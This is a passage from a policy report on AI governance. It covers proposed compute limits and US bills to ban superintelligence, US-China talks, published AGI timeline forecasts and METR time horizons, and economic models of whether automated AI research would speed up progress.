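Governments could also agree to limit compute in every country, including their own. Limits on compute are easier to verify than limits on algorithms, because inspectors can count chips, and large data centres use too much power to hide easily. But any fixed limit on compute allows more capable AI as algorithms improve, and so will the one in the November rule.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate verification, which shows whether a country is keeping an agreement, from enforcement, which penalizes violations. They point to several proposals for verification but find few concrete ones for enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions. Some contributors to the Perry World House collection think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and propose an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses.

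The United States could use chip exports to enforce the agreement by threatening to cut off any country that broke it. It can make that threat only to a country that still gets its chips. If it has already cut China off, it has to offer to restore access in return for compliance.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It would also bar exports of advanced chips to any country without comparable protections. Allies with weak rules would therefore lose access, and China could in principle gain it by adopting such protections.

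Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 23 September with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could force companies to dissolve. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

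The ban's scope is less clear. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, the bill would ban AGI as well as superintelligence, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some models already in use. The Los Angeles Times and Common Dreams describe the definition as applying only to systems that exceed human abilities. A developer would need to know which definition applies before starting a training run.

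The obvious objection to an American pause is that China would carry on. Senator Sanders's bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to keep others from building superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). But the pause would start whether or not those agreements were in place.

On the earlier numbers, whether it is sensible for the United States to go first depends on the value China gives *c*. Suppose a law visibly holds American companies to the baseline pace. If both governments put *c* at 40, China does best by holding back, which gets it 60 rather than 44. If China instead puts *c* at 10, it accelerates and expects 74, while the United States, by its own estimate of the risk, expects −4. A pause that ends automatically if inspectors find China accelerating would limit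 that loss, but the necessary inspections do not yet exist.

Some leaders of AI companies have said they would slow down if others did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. People who say this are describing a coordination game, in which they would hold back if they could trust the others to do the same.

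The superintelligence bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress, which Republicans control, and President Trump opposes its aims. Like the pending chip bills, it will lapse when this Congress ends.

### The talks after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, days after Washington announced its limits on rented chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gave the Chinese account, in which Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

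Neither statement limits how much compute a country may use or how fast it may develop AI. Even the military commitment would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer or a program chose a target. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran reported. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing objected to the new rule on renting them.

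The two presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even without a treaty, regular talks could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which makes mutual restraint possible in the RAND game. Each government would still need to see what the other's data centres are doing to rely on that restraint.

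## How near the thresholds are

A treaty, a chip ban and a waiting period for new models all take time to work, so a government choosing among them needs a rough estimate of how long it has. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and many are also predicting different events.

### What each forecast predicts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By that they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent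 chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Six weeks earlier, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, had given about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. In May, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave similar odds for a model that builds its successor with no human involvement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though this is a target, not a forecast.

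Larger groups expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares FRI's definition of AGI with those of other forecasters. FRI's definition requires an AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The median expert expects this in 2050. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which will make the prediction hard to score.

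The public forecasting site Metaculus collects forecasts about two kinds of general AI. The weaker kind has to pass language, exam and video-game tests. The stronger kind also has to pass for human in a long conversation and direct a robot to assemble a model car. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* describes an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 AI researchers.

| Forecaster and date | What has to exist | When | Method |
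|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Probably 2027 | Extrapolation and a model of AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 per cent before 2028 | The same |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | AI that does the whole AI research process | About 50 per cent by end of 2028 | Judgement |
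| Jack Clark, May 2026 | A model that builds its successor without people | About 30 per cent by 2027, 60 per cent by end of 2028 | Judgement |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Author's yearly prediction |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
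| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
| FRI panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than top-tenth professionals, within a cost limit | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Survey |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50 per cent by 2047 | Survey |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50 per cent by 2116 | The same survey |

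### How much the definitions explain

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast date for occupations is 69 years after the one for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap. Vive USA suggests that jobs would not disappear as soon as machines could do them, but the researchers surveyed were estimating when full automation would be technically possible. They probably pictured a test when they read "task" and a hospital or a building site when they read "occupation".

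The AI Futures Project and FRI's panel disagree about the speed of progress, and their different definitions do not explain the gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, as the AI Futures Project defines it, would be at least as able as FRI's AGI, although FRI also limits the cost of its AGI. It should therefore arrive later, but Lifland and colleagues think it may well arrive before 2028, two decades before the panel's median for AGI. That median would be later still if it did not assume that AGI arrives this century, which the panel considered 80 per cent likely. Part of the disagreement may arise because the panel answered in spring, before most of this year's new models and measurements.

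People who follow AI research closely and use the same definition disagree much less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A superhuman AI researcher is also a lower threshold than full recursive self-improvement (RSI). The definition compares AI working alone with people working alone. A company might pass that threshold but still do its best research with people and AI working together, and so keep people involved. A government worried about research without people should therefore treat the 2027 forecast as an early estimate of when that would begin.

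### Where the 2027 forecast comes from

As recently as August, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median estimate was around 2030. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, and this changed their minds more than anything else.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the new date in several ways. They extrapolated "research taste", the skill of judging which ideas are worth testing, at the recent pace of progress, which gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's chart of how much research AI carries out gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. These results are less independent than they seem, because several rely on data from Anthropic.

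The most elaborate method gave the earliest date, February 2027. Lifland and colleagues took their existing model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only the futures that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4 per cent of the simulated futures had reached that speedup by November. Since the model's probability for what has apparently happened was so low, its predictions of what comes next may also be wrong. They are still trying to explain the discrepancy.

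METR is uncertain of its estimate and would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the old pace or as high as 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

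### What a time horizon measures

Many forecasts, including earlier ones from the AI Futures Project, start from METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. Models failed more often on tasks that took people longer. METR fitted a curve to these results to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent.

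The length refers to human working time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and the horizon does not imply that it can work unattended for two hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that length is informative because models tend to have the knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months.

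In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, its score no longer shows how much it has improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results from 20 November. METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

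### Extrapolating from 16 hours

If the horizon keeps doubling every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from 16 hours to *H* hours is

*d* × log₂(*H* / 16).

A working month is about 167 hours, and a working year about 2,000. Counting from May 2026, the dates are:

| 50 per cent horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
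| One working year | 7.0 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The doubling time matters more than the starting point. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table comes one doubling earlier, which is four to seven months. A doubling time of seven months instead of four puts the one-year horizon 21 months later.

Nobody knows whether either rate will last. *METR Time Horizons* sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true: models reach top scores on these tests without becoming AGI, the fast doubling slows in 2026 or 2027, or AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

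It is also unclear what horizon would count as a threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, the forecasters who have relied on this method most, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They had begun to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Why half the tasks is not enough

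Employers would soon dismiss someone who failed half of all assignments, so a 50 per cent success rate may be too low a standard. Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of only about four hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). That is two doublings below 16 hours, so requiring 80 per cent success delays each date in the table by 8 to 14 months.

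A simple curve fits both figures. If *t* is the length of a task in hours, the model succeeds with probability

16 / (16 + *t*).

This gives a success rate of 50 per cent at 16 hours and 80 per cent at four hours. For 99 per cent success, *t* is about 0.16 hours, or ten minutes. Two points are too few to make that last figure trustworthy, but it shows that a model with a 16-hour horizon may be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

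An AI model's failures matter less when they are easy to detect. A model with a 50 per cent chance of getting each step right will finish a project that needs ten successful steps in a row about once in a thousand attempts. But if a computer can check each step, the model can retry that step until it succeeds. Five independent attempts at one step give it a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. So AI can be very useful for programming or mathematics, where software can test a program or check a proof, but still be unreliable at choosing a research direction, where a mistake may take months to show.

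Companies also find it easier to train models on work that a computer can check. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens what worked, and this needs a clear signal of success. METR's November tests included work without such a signal. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another test, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are directly relevant to automated AI research, which requires somebody to decide what is worth measuring and which arguments are good.

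Naam compares the benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. On real tasks at Google, models succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the work would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, even after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are skilled but new to the particular job, and someone who knows the work well may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this still leaves a gap of three or four times. The company data are also biased, because people hand over harder and vaguer work as models improve, which can hold down the success rate.

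A one-month horizon at 80 per cent success is 9.3 doublings from OpenAI's October 2026 figure of 16 minutes. It would be reached in late 2029 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in early 2032 if it doubles every seven. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend, so both dates may be too early for messy work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on its capability index.

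### Did progress plateau?

Results since February contradict the claim by Brookings that AI progress had plateaued because scaling seemed to have "hit a wall".

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Epoch fitted several straight lines and upward-bending curves to past results, then checked which best predicted results it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had found a way to improve models besides making them larger, though Brookings may have been right that size alone was bringing smaller gains.

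The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress continued at roughly the same rate.

Scores on some individual tests rose much faster. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the goal by trial and error. The best models scored below 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March. Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the foundation's standard setup. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025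 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, though Epoch corrected the problem set in between.

AI's work in mathematics has since gone beyond benchmarks. In *AI #196* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the field. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If it stands, it would be a remarkable achievement in the kind of work that computers can verify.

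It is less certain that progress across the industry sped up again this year. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But growth was only 1.4 times as fast when METR included all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The difference may be because Anthropic was catching up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

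Benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a small rise in a score can reflect a large gain in ability, and a large rise a small gain. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent in six months, but that does not mean AI became a hundred times more capable. For the same reason, a flat score on a test that models have nearly mastered would not show a plateau. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that AI has plateaued, but not to predict when AGI will arrive.

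### How earlier forecasts fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the last 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still predicted too little, as did Todd himself in March 2025. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

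FRI's median of 2050 may be too late, because it comes from the kinds of forecasters who have recently underestimated AI progress. But Todd mostly scored progress in what models can do, and someone can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right about how long it will take AI to do nearly all office work.

The best-known predictions about AI have often been too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and counted one as a success, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists by 2021, but hospitals still need them. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and it was not. The site also counts two other forecasts for 2025 as misses: Sam Altman's that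 AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code.

The ledger covers the loudest predictions, so its score is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Amodei's miss also fits Todd's rule. In September 2026 Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI was writing almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, so Amodei's prediction was about a year early for those companies. Hinton's prediction concerned a whole occupation, and it is still wrong long after its deadline.

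The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been too early in some cases and too late in others. When its scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his own forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Three months later it thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

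Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and the group publishes its reasons. But its dates moved by years within months, and another report like METR's could move them again in either direction. A government that set chip policy by the group's latest median would have loosened controls last winter and tightened them this autumn.

### Forecasters with a stake

People inside AI companies, who see unreleased models but also have money at stake, now mostly predict that research will soon be automated. Clark's odds and OpenAI's target are two examples, and the blog post *2027* reports two more from Google. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said in October that it was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told investors that he expected RSI to speed up the company's work further over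 the next twelve months.

Todd's results suggest discounting such predictions without dismissing them. His rule is that the actual wait will be one to three times as long as the company predicted. By that rule, counting from today, OpenAI would reach its target between March 2028 and late 2030. This is only a rough guide, because the rule is based on six-month predictions and OpenAI's target is well over six months away.

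The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI models, but it campaigns for a pause in frontier development, and an early date makes a pause more urgent. Benaich runs a firm that invests in AI companies. His report usefully grades its own predictions. Of the ten for the past year, it rated two correct, five partly correct and three wrong, Lee notes.

### Dates a government could use

The evidence supports a range for each threshold better than it supports any single year:

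| Threshold | Earliest date to take seriously | Most likely | Late but still reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research, with AI researchers at least as good as the best people | 2027 | 2028–2030 | Early to mid-2030s |
| AGI, across nearly all cognitive work | End of 2027 | Early to mid-2030s | Around 2050 |

These dates are judgements. For automated research, the early date comes from the AI Futures Project. The middle of the range fits Kokotajlo's September forecast, Clark's odds, OpenAI's discounted target and the extrapolations to tasks that take a month or a year. The late date allows for the slow growth on real tasks inside OpenAI and the models' weak judgement in METR's tests. For AGI, the Metaculus date is near the middle of the range, and the late date comes from FRI's panel.

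Automated research could arrive in 2027, but the argument for that date depends heavily on about a year of data from one company, most of which the public cannot see. It would arrive after 2035 only if progress slowed sharply, or if judgement proved much harder to train than coding or mathematics. The early forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so rules such as Amodei's waiting period would push the dates back.

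None of these forecasts gives a date for a decisive strategic advantage, which would take longer to reach and for which there is no comparable trend to extrapolate. But chips bought today and used for five years will still be running in late 2031, after the most likely dates for automated AI research.

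## Whether AI that builds AI would speed up without limit

AI could take over most AI research and still leave the pace of progress roughly where it is. Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades without setting off an explosion. The threshold argument therefore needs separate evidence for its second claim, that progress gets faster and faster once AI does the research. The case that it might rests on a feedback loop:

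1. AI models do research. They propose changes to how models learn, write the code and run experiments.
2. Some experiments lead to better software, which here includes algorithms and training data as well as code.
3. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
4. The larger workforce does more research, and the loop starts again.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a possible error of ten times in either direction. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, a token being the fragment of text a model produces at each step. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, and dividing the first figure by the second gives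 the estimate. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that no computing power would be used to serve customers.

Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build.

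### When each doubling takes less time than the last

In the simplest model, the level of software *A* depends on *R*, all the research done so far:

*A* = *R*ʳ

The exponent *r* measures how much software improves as research accumulates. Once AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research done each month is proportional to *A*.

To double *A*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but it has twice the workforce. The time it takes changes by a factor of

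2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the last. The workforce has only doubled, so the doubling takes about 35 per cent longer. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs only about 1.8 times as much research, so it takes about 11 per cent less time. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent rate that Chan and colleagues use:

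| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 per cent longer | 65 months | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | 1.6 months | 28 months |

These futures look similar at first, even though they eventually differ enormously. After one year, software is about 4.6 times better with an *r* of 0.7, 6.3 times better with an *r* of 1 and 7.9 times better with an *r* of 1.2. Measurements of software progress are rough, so a government might not know for a year or more which of the three was happening. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that an explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

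Taken literally, the model with an *r* of 1.2 reaches infinity after about 41 months, but this shouldn't be read as a forecast. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software will approach physical and computational limits. How much software can improve before then is unknown. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress compressed into months, which requires *r* to stay above 1 for a while but not forever.

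### What is known about *r*

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. Their organisation, Forethought, then published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, in which Davidson and Houlden also hold compute constant. Their model adds the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and the losses when many researchers work in parallel.

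The usual source for estimates of *r* is Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's work for Epoch AI, which used historical data from three subfields of AI. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all values at which progress would accelerate. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

Using averages from these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation, if nothing else got in the way. But the averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising, since researchers duplicate each other's work, which Chan and colleagues themselves list as a friction. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace, and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold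 speed-up would take about 23 months, which is still fast but shows that the timing doesn't depend on *r* alone.

The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Companies were buying far more chips during the years the data cover, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from compute, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, so their estimate depends on how the field is defined.

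Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower return of 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled. They count chips among the inputs, whereas Ho and Whitfill count only people. Chan and colleagues reason that a return to labour alone should be lower than a return to all inputs, but Ho and Whitfill's labour-only estimate is the higher of the two, so at least one estimate is probably far off. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

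### If experiments need chips

Researchers need to test their ideas, and most tests use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute for experiments and the rest for final training runs. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

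Chan and colleagues argue that extra researchers are valuable because progress would surely slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many today. That is true, but it doesn't follow that having ten times more would help as much. Chips sit idle when a laboratory has too few researchers, but once it has enough to keep the chips busy, there is little for additional researchers to do.

Economists describe such cases with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other. Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *E* the compute for experiments, both relative to today. With equal weights, the speed of research is

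(½*T*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ (rho) measures how well one input substitutes for the other. If ρ is negative, research requires both, and even unlimited thinking can speed it up only to a certain limit. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reports that a ρ of −0.2 would limit the speed-up to about 30-fold (the formula above gives 32), even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

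The table shows what a thousandfold increase in thinking would do at several values of ρ, and what would happen if the company then lost half its chips for experiments:

| ρ | Speed-up from 1,000 times more thinking | Speed lost if experimental compute is halved |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (experiments are essential) | 2 times | 50 per cent |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 43 per cent |
| 0 | 32 times | 29 per cent |
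| 0.2 (thinking can replace many experiments) | 96 times | 12 per cent |

The more compute limits research, the slower the runaway, and the more a government can do about it by using export controls to withhold chips. Someone who predicts both that research will become a hundred times faster and that chip controls will decide who benefits is making opposite assumptions about how much compute limits research. The case for controls is strongest between these extremes, where research could become ten times faster and chips would still matter a lot.

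AI researchers run on chips too, so a ban shrinks the workforce as well as the number of experiments. But if OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, a company with a sixteenth of its compute could still run more than a million. Sixteen to one is roughly the American advantage over China that 80,000 Hours estimated. How much the smaller workforce would matter depends on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If a million are already more than enough, controls do little by shrinking the workforce either.

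### How strongly compute limits research

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. Davidson himself thinks a value of −0.2 overstates the bottleneck in the simple formula. In a reply to a reader, he accepted the objection that the ratio of researchers to compute has varied enormously over the years without either becoming a hard limit.

He thought the objection was weaker if researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier model. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run thousands of small experiments but only a few large ones. Chips are only a mild constraint if small experiments show what will work at full size, but otherwise research could stall however clever the researchers are. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that an explosion through software alone would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. More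 efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for training and experiments by the same proportion.

Some evidence supports the stronger constraint. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports University of Chicago research that found, roughly, that the algorithms that most improve large models also take the most compute to find and test. But researchers have been extrapolating from very small models for years, and more research could improve those extrapolations.

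Compute can also limit what an algorithm is worth once somebody has found it. Past improvements have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version in which capability *C* depends on training compute *T* and algorithms *A* as follows (*T* here is compute and no longer thinking):

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further does nothing. A rival with *T* at 10 can't get past 100, even if it steals every algorithm. A tenfold advantage in chips then becomes a hundredfold advantage in capability, so chip controls would matter a great deal. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they were building large models, and a company short of chips would look for other algorithms.

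### A lead can grow without a runaway

The compounding argument for controls can hold even if *r* is 1 or lower. Suppose research speed is proportional to a country's chips and *r* is 0.7, which means progress slows down after automation. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips then takes ten times as long for each doubling of its software. If the leader's first doubling takes 4.5 months, the follower's takes 45. By then the leader has completed about five doublings, and its software is 16 times better than the follower's. If *r* were 1, the leader would complete ten doublings in that time, and its software would be 512 times better.

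Both results assume that the follower copies nothing, which is unrealistic. They still show that a government deciding on export controls should worry less about whether AI progress will explode and more about how much research speed depends on chips, because controls can be useful without an explosion and can achieve little even if one happens.

### The parts AI cannot speed up

Research involves many steps, and speeding up only some of them soon stops helping. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so the company can train slightly less than twice as many models for the same money. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easy to check and progress then stalls on the rest. Some of the easy parts also have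 little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

The frictions differ in how much anyone knows about them:

- **Tasks that resist automation.** In theory, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite these, but there are no data on which tasks will prove hardest.
- **Data.** Text from the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace past 2028. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. In biology they have to wait for real experiments.
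- **Time.** Frontier training runs can take three months or more. A company that retrained from scratch each time could complete only about four generations a year, although it can also keep improving a model it has already trained.

Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to add a delay between generations of AI. Unlike a chip ban, this would slow the loop of AI building AI even if experiments needed few chips.

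Progress could also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI is more likely in the near term to accelerate at narrow, easily checked work, such as optimising algorithms, than at economically valuable work in general. A country could then have AI that improves its own code very quickly but is only somewhat better at running a factory. That is little comfort to anyone worried about cyberattack, because the acceleration would be in software, but it is more reassuring about military power that depends on building physical things.

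### What AI companies have measured

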